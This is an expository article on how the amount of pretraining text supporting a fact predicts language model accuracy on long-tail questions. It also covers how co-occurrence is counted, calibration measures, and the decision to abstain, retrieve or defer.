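# Pretraining-data frequency as a predictor of language model errors on long-tail questions

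## Pretraining, rare facts and what it means to defer

A language model working from memory is more likely to give the correct birthplace for the poet Dante (Florence) than for Cecco Angiolieri (Siena), a lesser poet of the same generation. The two questions have the same form and neither requires reasoning, but encyclopedias, guidebooks and school essays often repeat Dante's birthplace, while far fewer pages give Angiolieri's. The largest models may well answer both correctly, but the same difference then appears with more obscure poets, such as one whose only mention on the web is an entry in a regional dictionary of biography.

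A fact's *data support* is the amount of training text that bears on it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about Dante whose answer is Florence. A document bears on that answer, roughly, if it mentions both. A *long-tail question* is one whose answer has little data support.

Long-tail questions are a bigger problem because models mostly answer them instead of declining. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the usual failure as a fluent false statement with no sign of doubt. A wrong birthplace for a minor poet reads exactly like a right one, so it would help to know, when a model answers, how much pretraining text supports the answer.

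### How a model comes to hold facts

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts it slightly to make the real continuation more likely. Each document that contains "Dante was born in Florence" makes the model slightly more likely to complete "Dante was born in" with "Florence". If the model learns Dante's birthplace, it does so only as a by-product of predicting text.

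A language model predicts text in units called *tokens*. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare surname may be split into four or five. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its predictions. *Kimi K3*, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, reports pretraining four models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model was therefore trained on nearly 700 tokens per parameter. The parameters cannot store that much text word for word. The model retains some of it and loses much of it, which is why it matters how often a fact appears in the training text.

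In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named the task of answering without documents or search *closed-book question answering*. They compared it to an exam for which the student has to memorize the material beforehand, unlike an open-book exam, where the student can look things up. Many assistants now have a search tool, but closed-book performance still matters because an assistant has to decide whether to search before it has read anything.

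### Facts and how often text mentions them

Measuring how much text bears on a fact requires defining what counts as a single fact. Researchers usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues define a model as knowing this triple if it can fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___" with the right object. A template can also turn a triple into a question, and *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) builds thousands of test questions this way from an online database of triples.

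The relation is easy to overlook, but it matters because the same two names can appear in different facts. Dante was born in Florence and was also exiled from it (Dante, exiled-from, Florence). A page on his exile mentions both names but may not mention his birth.

Some facts are mentioned far more often than others. Badhe and colleagues describe the distribution in web text as roughly a *power law*, like the one linguists call Zipf's law in word counts. The second most common item appears about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. The table below illustrates this with invented counts for a million facts about birthplaces, ranked from most to least mentioned, where the fact at rank *r* appears in 1,000,000/*r* documents.

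| Documents mentioning the fact | Number of facts | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 10 | 20% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 90 | 16% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 900 | 16% |
| 100 to 999 | 9,000 | 16% |
| 10 to 99 | 90,000 | 16% |
| fewer than 10 | 900,000 | 16% |

In this imaginary collection of a million facts, 900,000 appear in fewer than ten documents each. The ten best-known facts have more mentions than those 900,000 combined. The mean is about 14 documents per fact but the median is two, so the mean is a poor guide to the typical fact. Real collections follow this pattern only approximately, and the slope varies among them.

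A model's accuracy therefore depends on how the test picks its facts, and the same model could score poorly on one test and well on another. If a test picks facts at random from the million, almost all its questions will be long-tail questions. If it picks them in proportion to how often people write about them, more than half its questions will come from the top thousand.

It also explains why researchers nearly always plot accuracy against data support on a *logarithmic* scale, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same width. On an ordinary axis one metre long, running from zero to a million documents, the 99.9% of the million facts with fewer than 1,000 documents would all sit in the first millimetre. On a logarithmic axis, each row of the table gets its own section. Kandpal and colleagues group their questions in the same way, into those with 1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100,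 and so on. The scale also fits the likely effect of extra text, since ten more documents could plausibly determine whether a model learns a fact that has three, but can hardly matter for one that has 50,000.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Data support would be a new signal about whether to trust an answer, in addition to the model's confidence. A model assigns a probability to each token it produces, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer. If "Siena" takes two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.72. In this literature, *confidence* usually means this number or a variant of it. Variants exist partly because the product shrinks as an answer gets longer. Confidence can also be measured by asking the model to state a percentage, or by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree.

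There are two quite separate things one can want from confidence. One is *calibration*, that the numbers mean what they appear to mean. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure of failure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts the *n* answers into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers:

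ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Zero is perfect, though the value shifts somewhat with the choice of bins.

The other desirable property is *discrimination*, which means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it as the proportion of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

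A confidence signal can be perfectly calibrated and still not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about famous poets and 50 about minor ones, gets 45 and 15 right respectively, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is zero. But every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5, and using the signal to choose which answers to check is no better than choosing at random. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy is always perfectly calibrated.

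If the answers stay the same and only the confidence changes, to 0.9 for the famous poets and 0.3 for the minor ones, calibration is still perfect, since 45 out of 50 is 90% and 15 out of 50 is 30%. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and 750 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or 0.81, and the whole improvement comes from knowing which poets are famous.

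A confidence signal can also have the opposite fault, discriminating well but being badly calibrated. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a signal that never rises above 0.001 and still separates right from wrong answers perfectly. This fault is fairly easy to repair by rescaling the numbers using a set of questions with known answers, and Guo and colleagues compare several ways of doing so. Poor discrimination is harder to repair, because a rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order does not change the AUROC. Sorting the answers better requires information that the confidence did not already contain, which data support might provide.

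### Abstaining, retrieving and deferring

When a system has reason to doubt its answer, it can *abstain*, giving no answer. It can also *retrieve*, which means searching for relevant text and reading it before answering, or *defer*, which means passing the question to a person or another system to answer. For the question about Cecco, the system could say "I don't know", look in an encyclopedia, or email a specialist in Italian literature.

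People often conflate the three as ways of being careful, but they go wrong in different ways. Abstaining avoids a possible error but guarantees that the question goes unanswered. It is easy to overdo because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) observes, a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes but is useless. Some reasons to abstain also have nothing to do with missing knowledge. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), includes questions that nobody could answer and questions a system ought not to answer. We can learn little about those from data support.

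With retrieval, the model still writes the answer, but the search may find nothing or find a page about a different Cecco. Facts that few pages mention are hard to learn in training, and they also give a search engine few pages to find. Still, the model may be able to answer from one good page, even if that page was not enough for it to learn the fact in training.

Whether a model should defer depends on how well the other party would handle that particular question, as well as on the model's own uncertainty. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates this with a model that screens for melanoma and can pass difficult cases to a doctor. If the model is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment but the doctor is even worse, the patient is better off with the model's guess. The same holds for questions about obscure poets. A fact that is rare in web text is probably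 unfamiliar to passers-by as well, so deferring to one of them would gain nothing, but a specialist may know it.

Lin and colleagues point out that a model may be unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Ambiguity calls for a clarifying question, and missing knowledge for retrieval or deferral. A single confidence number doesn't show which is the cause. A model might hesitate over "Where was the poet Angiolieri from?" because it has seen little about him, or because "from" could mean his birthplace or his family's seat. An estimate of data support would be evidence only about the first cause, which is a reason to hope it might be useful alongside confidence.

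### The argument in four premises

The case for using data support to decide when to defer can be set out as follows.

1. Support predicts accuracy: the more pretraining text bears on a fact, the likelier a model is to answer a question about it correctly.
2. A model can estimate its own support for an answer, without access to the training data.
3. The estimate adds to confidence: among answers that have the same confidence, those with higher estimated support are right more often.
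4. Acting on the estimate improves results: a system that uses it together with confidence, in choosing whether to answer, abstain, retrieve or defer, does better than one that uses confidence alone.

The first premise is about averages, and a strong trend across thousands of questions can have many exceptions. The second is needed because the people who run a model often cannot search its training text, and even when they can, counting occurrences as each question arrives may be too slow. A model might also easily satisfy the second premise superficially, by rating only how famous the subject sounds. Dante's fame would then count in favor of any claim about him, even an obscure one.

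The third premise looks the weakest. A model's confidence comes from the same training as the rest of its behavior, so scarce text may already show up as low confidence. In the example of the 100 questions, information about which poets are minor would help a model a great deal if it reports 0.6 for every answer. It would change nothing if the model already reports 0.3 for the minor poets and 0.9 for the rest. An estimate of support might therefore be redundant even if support predicts accuracy very well and the model estimates it very well.

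An estimate can add information without changing what anyone does. Suppose a system answers whenever its estimated chance of being right is above one half, and the support estimate lowers that chance from 0.8 to 0.7 for a doubtful answer. The system still gives the answer. The fourth premise holds only if the estimate moves some answers across the threshold, and if searching, asking a specialist or not answering would have been better than giving the answers that are withheld as a result.

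## How the data support for a fact is counted

Testing whether support predicts accuracy requires a measure of support. Ideally, this would be the number of pretraining documents that state the fact or give enough information to work it out. Finding that number would require reading and judging every document, so researchers instead count the *relevant documents*, those that mention both the subject and the answer. This number is the *co-occurrence count* of the subject and answer.

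This count ignores the relation between the names. Kandpal and colleagues justify counting this way with an earlier finding that text that mentions both the subject and object of a triple often states the triple too. This is true only on average. *When Not to Trust Language Models* points out that a model may do well on one relation between two names and badly on another, because people write about the first relation more.

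### Numbers that resemble support

The co-occurrence count is easy to confuse with the number of documents that mention the subject, the number that mention the answer, or the subject's popularity outside the corpus. The table gives invented figures for three facts.

| | Dante was born in Florence | Dante's mother was Bella | Cecco Angiolieri was born in Siena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention the subject | 200,000 | 200,000 | 500 |
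| Documents that mention the answer | 3,000,000 | 1,000 | 700,000 |
| Documents that mention both | 60,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The subject's frequency and page views make the question about Dante's mother look as easy as the one about his birthplace, although 150 times fewer documents are relevant to it. The answer's frequency makes Cecco's birthplace look well supported, but only because Siena is a well-known city. Two names can't appear together in more documents than mention the rarer one, so support is low whenever either name is rare, but it can also be low when both are common.

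Real models show the same gap between a famous subject and a well-supported fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from their accuracy on factual questions, used questions about subjects such as universities, museums and bridges, often about the founding year. Models recognized the names of prominent institutions much more often than those of obscure ones, but prominence was only weakly related to whether they got dates right. This fits the idea that each fact needs enough mentions of its own.

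### Linking names to entities

A search for the word "Florence" also finds Florence Nightingale. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this with an *entity linker*, a program that uses context to determine which person, place or thing a name refers to and labels it with a unique identifier. They ran it over five text collections and stored, for each entity, a list of the documents that mention it. Suppose Dante's list contains documents 12, 40 and 77, and Florence's contains 12, 77, 93 and 105. Documents 12 and 77 appear in both lists, so the co-occurrence count is two. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

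The questions and their answers must also be linked to entities. The question about Dante's birthplace, for example, has several accepted answers, including "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy". Kandpal and colleagues took the most common entity among the accepted answers and paired it with whichever entity in the question appeared with it most often. They dropped a question if the linker found no entity in it or its answers, or if the count was zero, since a zero probably meant a linking error. Dropping zero counts also removes any question whose fact really is missing from the corpus.

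To check the counts, they sampled 300 question-answer pairs from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and read one randomly chosen relevant document for each. The document contained enough information to answer the question in 33% of cases, some useful information but not enough in 27%, and nothing useful in the remaining 40%. For example, one question asks which New York building designed by a certain architect was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A page that names him as the architect of the Chrysler Building but doesn't give its height record is useful but not enough. The rule for choosing the question's entity may partly explain the unhelpful documents. In this example, it would probably select New York instead of the architect, and many pages mention both New York and the Chrysler Building.

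A count of 100 relevant documents therefore means about 33 that contain enough information to answer the question. That share probably varies by relation, and the check gives only one figure for all relations. Variation matters because it can change the order of the questions, while a constant share would only make every count too high by the same factor. The check also doesn't measure how many useful documents the linker missed.

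Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether counting documents for just one of the two entities would be enough. Across all questions, accuracy also rose with the number of documents that mention the subject, and with the number that mention the answer. But among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents, neither count correlated with accuracy. Their explanation is that common names tend to appear alongside many other names, so a count for one entity predicts accuracy only to the extent that it reflects the count for the pair. Linking errors may account for some of this result, since a pair that seems to appear together in three documents may appear together in many more under names that the linker missed.

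Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found the same ordering with a measurement taken inside the model. They tested how well a linear function could reproduce a model's step from a subject to its object, such as from John Lennon to the Beatles. The quality of the fit correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together, at 0.66 with the subject's frequency, and at 0.59 with the object's.

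### Sequences, sentences and strings

Documents are a convenient unit for counting, but training usually cuts text into sequences of a fixed length, so a long document may have Dante in one sequence and Florence in the next. Merullo and colleagues wrote a tool, Batch Search, that counts pairs within the actual training sequences. It searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms in about a day, using 900 processors. The counts were only slightly lower than those for whole documents, with a slope of 0.94 between the two, so the document is a good enough unit for most purposes. Batch Search's main advantage is that it can also count how often a pair had appeared by any given point in training.

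*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter unit, counting a fact whenever both of its entities appeared in one sentence under any of their known aliases. This excludes pages that mention the two names in unrelated paragraphs. It also excludes "He was born in Siena" when the poet's name is in the previous sentence, as it often is in encyclopedias and biographies.

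All these methods need a list of names or entities in advance. A *suffix array* makes it possible to count any string on demand. Take the text "to be or not to be". It has six suffixes, one starting at each word, and in alphabetical order they are:

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

Every suffix that begins with "to be" is now in one block, lines 5 and 6, so the phrase occurs twice. To count a phrase in a huge text, a program only has to find the first and last lines of its block by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

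In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built such indexes for 5 trillion tokens of public training text. An index for 1.4 trillion tokens took two days to build and uses 10 terabytes of disk. Counting a phrase in it takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, so anyone with the corpus and the storage can count strings while a user waits. Users can also combine strings, for example to search for documents that contain "Dante" and either "Florence" or "Firenze".

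Counting strings also suits questions that aren't about named entities, such as who said "I think, therefore I am". *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether counts of short word sequences from questions and answers can help detect errors.

### Paraphrase, shared names and unstated facts

String counts are inaccurate when one thing has several names or several things share a name. A Wikipedia article on the American football player Josh Allen refers to his team as "the Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team", and also uses "Buffalo" for the city. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses the places where the article calls the team "Buffalo" or "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also counts mentions of the city.

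Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *LMEnt* to introduce a set of small models trained only on English Wikipedia, with labels for the entities mentioned in the text. The labels come from Wikipedia's hyperlinks, an entity linker, and a *coreference* program, which works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. In a test on 1,000 entities, judged by a language model, at least 97% of the passages found through these labels were about the right entity, even when there were many passages. The figure fell to 84% for a plain search for the entity's main name, and to 27% for a search that ignored capital letters and included aliases. Aliases can help catch paraphrases, but here they brought in so many names shared with other entities that they did more harm than good.

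Missed paraphrases may matter less for long-tail questions. Gottesman and colleagues found that when a subject and answer appeared together in ten passages or fewer, those passages named both explicitly. Among very common facts, explicit naming was more frequent for the facts the model got right. Perhaps a model learns less from a passage that uses "the team" than from one that gives the team's name, but other differences between the facts could also explain the result.

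Counting names can miss text that supports a fact. For example, a page may call Cecco "the Sienese poet" without mentioning Siena. Christoph and colleagues trained eight small models and fitted a curve to their accuracy. The curve gives a 12% chance of a correct answer for facts with a count of zero. Some of those correct answers are luck, because the test was multiple choice. The researchers also suggest that the matching may have missed some mentions, and that models can infer a fact from related ones or make an educated guess. *When Not to Trust Language Models* notes that a model can often guess a person's nationality from their name.

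Leaving out text in other languages causes a similar undercount. Kandpal and colleagues counted only English documents, although some of the models they tested were also trained on many other languages. An Italian page on Cecco may well have helped such a model. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) instead counts facts within each language and across all of them, and finds that frequency strongly predicts recall.

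Data support measures a model's exposure to a fact, not how well attested the fact is. If fifty websites copy one paragraph about Cecco, the count goes up by fifty, even though there is still only one source. This is correct provided the developer did not remove the duplicates, because the model trains on every copy. A widely copied mistake therefore has plenty of data support. Exposure also rises without a new source if a developer has a language model reword the paragraph in twenty ways and trains on the results, but nobody outside the company can count the rewordings. Exposure also depends on how many times training goes through the text. Gottesman and colleagues trained some models on one pass through Wikipedia and others on six, and a count of documents is the same for both.

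### Estimating support when the corpus is closed

Most developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders have to estimate support from something else, such as counts in a different corpus. Kandpal and colleagues compared the counts for TriviaQA questions across their five collections using *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two lists have the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, and the lowest were all for comparisons with Wikipedia. The collections all draw on public writing, mostly from the web, and the same people and places are popular in all of them. This is the main reason to think that proxies can work.

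Kandpal and colleagues used this approach for OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training text is not public. They counted documents in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scaled up the counts to allow for GPT-3's larger corpus. They warn that the results are uncertain. Rare facts are a particular problem because a fact missing from the small collection gets an estimate of zero, even though it may appear several times in the larger one. The high correlations also may not extend to rare facts, since TriviaQA mostly asks about facts that have 100 to 100,000 relevant documents.

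The other option is to use an entity's popularity. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses monthly Wikipedia page views, which are easy to look up, on the assumption that people write more about the things they read about. Other researchers use *sitelinks*, the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the entity. Page views seem to be the better choice. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, their correlation with whether models recognized an entity was 0.77, against 0.50 for sitelinks, and sitelinks added nothing once page views were known. The likely reason is that views of English pages reflect how much people write in English, while sitelinks reflect the number of languages. However, the 0.77 figure comes from only 78 questions.

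Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with name counts in a real training corpus, the 7.4 trillion tokens behind the open OLMo models. They counted names with infini-gram, after removing ambiguous aliases such as "us" for the United States. The average rank correlation between page views and counts was 0.76, but for each type of entity, such as people or places, they had kept only the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned out of 5,000. If page views separated those two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random, the correlation would already be 0.75.

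Within the groups, the correlation was much lower, at 0.41 for the most mentioned entities and 0.10 for the least mentioned. Some drop is expected, because entities in the same group differ less from one another. Even so, page views apparently help distinguish famous subjects from obscure ones but are hardly any use for ranking the obscure ones. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) also found only a weak correlation, about 0.34, between page views and how often names appear in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

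Gottesman and colleagues plotted the accuracy of their largest model against page views for the subject and for the answer, the number of passages that mention each, and the number that mention both. Accuracy followed the last of these most closely. The same was true of three models from other developers, which were trained on much more than Wikipedia. Counting the Wikipedia passages that mention both the subject and the answer therefore seems a better proxy than page views, even when the model's training corpus is unavailable, as long as one knows which pair to count.

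### Counting before the answer is known

Counting co-occurrence requires the names of both the subject and the answer. A researcher can take the answer from the answer key, but a system answering a user's question has no key. It can count the subject before it answers. Once the model has produced an answer, the system can also count how often the subject appears with that answer. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for the co-occurrence of the question's entity with the true answer and with the generated answer.

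If a model says that Cecco was born in Siena, the counts for its answer and the correct answer are the same. If it says Florence, the counts differ, but the one for Florence may still be substantial. Cecco addressed sonnets to Dante, who was from Florence, so pages about Cecco are likely to mention the city. Ni and colleagues found that in 20% to 40% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, the name it gave appeared with the question's entity more often than the correct name did. For example, a model may name a film's producer when asked for its director.

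A curve of accuracy against support groups questions by how often the true answer appears with the subject, so it can't be applied directly to a model's answers. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions whose true answer appears with the subject in 100 documents. A model's answer that appears with the subject in 100 documents may not have a 60% chance of being right, because some answers with that count are wrong but happen to appear often with the subject. The accuracy of answers grouped by their own counts has to be measured separately.

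Choosing the possible answer that appears most often with the subject would not solve the problem, because the count doesn't show how the two are related. Asked where Dante died, a system that used this method would probably choose Florence, because far more pages mention him with Florence than with Ravenna, where he died.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* avoids the problem by using only the subject and the type of relation, which are both in the question. A system can then decide whether to search before it writes anything. But Dante's popularity is the same whether the question is about his mother or his birthplace, so only the type of relation can distinguish the two questions. It is also discouraging that Kandpal and colleagues found the subject's count did not predict accuracy on the questions with the least support, those whose pairs had fewer than five shared documents.

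## What experiments show about support and accuracy

Two independent 2022 studies measured how a model's accuracy on factual questions changes with data support. Kandpal and colleagues measured support by counting relevant documents, while *When Not to Trust Language Models* used the Wikipedia page views of the question's subject. Both found that accuracy rises with support. The models they tested are now old, but newer models show the same trend, and researchers still build on the studies' designs.

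### The founding studies and their successors

Kandpal and colleagues took their questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. They tested the BLOOM models, with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 20 billion. The training text of both families is public, so the researchers could count documents in each model's own training data. Each prompt gave the model four example questions with answers, then the test question. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched one of the accepted answers.

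On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when its pretraining data contained around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. That is a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in support. The model still got many questions wrong about facts that thousands of documents mention. Accuracy rose with the document count in every model tested and on both sets of questions.

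*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced a new test, PopQA, because existing test sets mostly ask about famous subjects. PopQA has about 14,000 questions built from randomly chosen database entries. They cover 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. The strongest of the ten models tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

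The study also calculated the correlation between the logarithm of the subject's page views and whether the model answered correctly (1 or 0). It was about 0.4 for the same GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. The small model's correlation may be so low because it got few questions right even about popular subjects, so its accuracy had little room to vary with popularity. The trend also depended on the relation being asked about. Accuracy rose steeply with popularity for questions about directors, but was high at all levels of popularity for questions about which country something is in.

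Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, found a similar trend in three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). They gave each model the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them. They used each paper's citation count as a proxy for data support, which is sensible because a citation usually puts the title and at least one author's name into another document. In two public training corpora, highly cited papers tended to appear more often with their first author's name.

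The error is the share of names on the true author list or the model's list that appear on only one of them. If a paper is by Rossi, Chen and Okafor and the model names Rossi, Chen and Smith, two of the four names are on only one list, so the error is 50%. The average error was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones, and the trend held for all three models and all eight scientific fields. These figures can't be compared directly with the accuracies from 2022, because a list of authors is much harder to produce than a single name.

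Another replication improves on how Kandpal and colleagues counted documents. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, studied nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining corpus is 97 million educational web pages. For each question, they used a search engine to retrieve the 100 most promising pages, kept those containing the answer, and had a language model judge whether the surrounding text answered the question. This removes most of the pages that mention both names without answering the question, but retrieving only 100 pages caps every count at 100.

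In the models with about 2 billion parameters, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with over 50 verified pages as on those with one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such trend, but they got at most 1.4% of questions right. Gu and colleagues also tested one of the larger models on questions for which they had found no supporting page. On Natural Questions, it got 0.8% of these right, compared with 19.6% of questions with at least one supporting page. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, it got 1.5% and 11.4% right, respectively.

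### Are rare questions simply harder?

All these results are correlations, so something other than rarity may be causing the errors. Questions about minor poets might have vaguer wording or more disputed answers than questions about Dante, and a model might do badly on them however much it had read about those poets. The unsupported questions in *NanoKnow* include one about who won "last year's" college basketball tournament, which is hard to answer without knowing when someone asked it.

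Kandpal and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how well people did. Five annotators had each answered some of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and the researchers scored one annotator's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The researchers suggest this is because questions about obscure subjects are more likely to ask for a simple fact, and because the Wikipedia pages are shorter, which makes the answer easier to find.

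The human comparison is good evidence that the rare questions aren't badly worded or confusing. But the annotators answered by reading rather than from memory, so the comparison can't rule out that some answers are harder to memorize. For example, an unusual surname that splits into five tokens may be easy to find on a page but hard to memorize.

The researchers also gave GPT-Neo models the 300 words of Wikipedia around each answer. This raised accuracy a great deal, especially on rare facts. The models were now most accurate on questions with few relevant documents, as people had been, which reversed the pattern seen when the models answered from memory.

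Gu and colleagues ran a similar test and got a different result. When they gave nanochat a passage containing the answer, accuracy still rose with the number of supporting pages, though less steeply than without the passage. The results may differ partly because Kandpal and colleagues used Wikipedia pages that annotators had chosen, while Gu and colleagues used web pages from the training corpus, where a rare fact may appear on only one or two mediocre pages.

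Their comparison of supported and unsupported SQuAD questions avoids this problem because every SQuAD question comes with a Wikipedia passage. With that passage, the larger model mentioned above got 67% of the supported questions right and 55% of the unsupported ones. Gu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that having seen a fact in training helps a model even when it can read the answer. The unsupported questions may also be harder. But even if difficulty explains the whole gap, an effect of that size is far too small to account for the results from memory, where the model's accuracy was more than seven times as high on the supported questions.

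### Removing text and adding it

The most direct way to test whether support causes accuracy is to change the training text and retrain the model. Kandpal and colleagues did this with C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. They first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on all of C4. Then they grouped the TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents, with each group covering a tenfold range, and picked 100 questions from each group. They deleted every document relevant to any of these questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model of the same size on the rest. They then compared the two models on the chosen questions.

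The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that had few, because the first model could hardly answer them either.

The researchers point out a weakness in the experiment. Both models went through their training text once, so the second had 30% fewer training steps and was slightly worse in general. The researchers tried to allow for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had removed, but a model with less training would probably do somewhat worse on those questions too. A better control would have been a third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% deleted. Even so, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain a large drop on well-documented facts.

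The experiment also provides limited evidence about the long tail. A hundred questions with fewer than 1,000 relevant documents each account for at most 100,000 documents, a tiny part of C4, so nearly all the deleted text must have been about common facts. The clear drop in accuracy was also on common facts. The experiment shows that a model loses a well-known fact when every page mentioning it is deleted, but it provides much less evidence about whether going from three pages to thirty would help with an obscure one.

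Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, added text to the training data instead of deleting it. They prepared thousands of short texts, including synthetic biographies, book passages and PopQA questions with their answers, and randomly assigned each one to appear between 0 and 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on this data, along with matching models trained without the added texts. The copies made up less than 0.1% of the training data, so the two sets of models were otherwise trained almost identically.

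Random assignment also rules out difficulty as the reason a model remembers frequent texts better, because a text that is hard to memorize is as likely to get many copies as an easy one. Wei and colleagues found that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. For example, a model remembers a password that appears once in 100 billion tokens better than one that appears once in 500 billion. A count of 100 documents may therefore indicate less support in a large corpus than in a small one, and a threshold that works for one model may be wrong for another.

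*Hubble* inserted identical copies of each text into the training data, while a hundred web pages about a real poet would word the facts in many different ways. Memorizing a repeated text is also easier than using it to answer a question with new wording. *Hubble* therefore gives strong evidence that repetition causes memorization, but weaker evidence about how many ordinary pages a model needs before it can answer a question.

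### The pull of names that appear together

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) investigated whether a model picks a name because that name appears most often with the subject, regardless of what the sentence says about that subject. They looked for this causal effect without altering any training text, using 32 BERT-type models, an older kind of language model that fills in a blank in a sentence.

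For example, in the training text, the web browser Safari appears in the same sentence as Apple 269 times and Google 256 times. If a model completes "Safari is a product of ___" with "Apple", it may have learned the fact or may just be giving the name that appears most often with Safari. The researchers therefore added sentences in which the name that appears most often with the subject is probably wrong, such as "Safari was sold to ___". They then compared how often a model gave that name with how often it gave the second most frequent one.

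A fair comparison has to allow for other differences between the two names. The standard formula for this is:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Here X is whether a name is the one that appears most often with the subject, Y is whether the model gives that name, and Z is the range that their co-occurrence count falls into, such as 100 to 1,000. The "do" means that X is set from outside, as in an experiment, rather than observed. The formula takes the probability of Y for a given X within each range, then averages these probabilities, weighting each range by how common it is. The effect is the difference between the results when X is true and when it is false.

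Appearing with the subject most often in the training data raised the chance that BERT-base would give a name by 18.5 percentage points. The effect averaged 17.8 points across 25 versions of the model that differed only in their random training seeds, and was 5.8 points for RoBERTa, a related model. It was less than half a point in models with random parameters, so it comes from training. The effect varied by relation, from about 2 points for places of birth to almost 58 for capitals.

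The formula gives a causal effect only if no unmeasured factor influences both which names appear together and which name the model produces. Elazar and colleagues say that this assumption can't be tested. Their result also concerns which answer a model gives, not whether that answer is right. It suggests that co-occurrence itself influences a model's answers. This helps when the name that appears most often with the subject is the correct answer, but leads the model to a wrong answer when it isn't, as with Dante's place of death.

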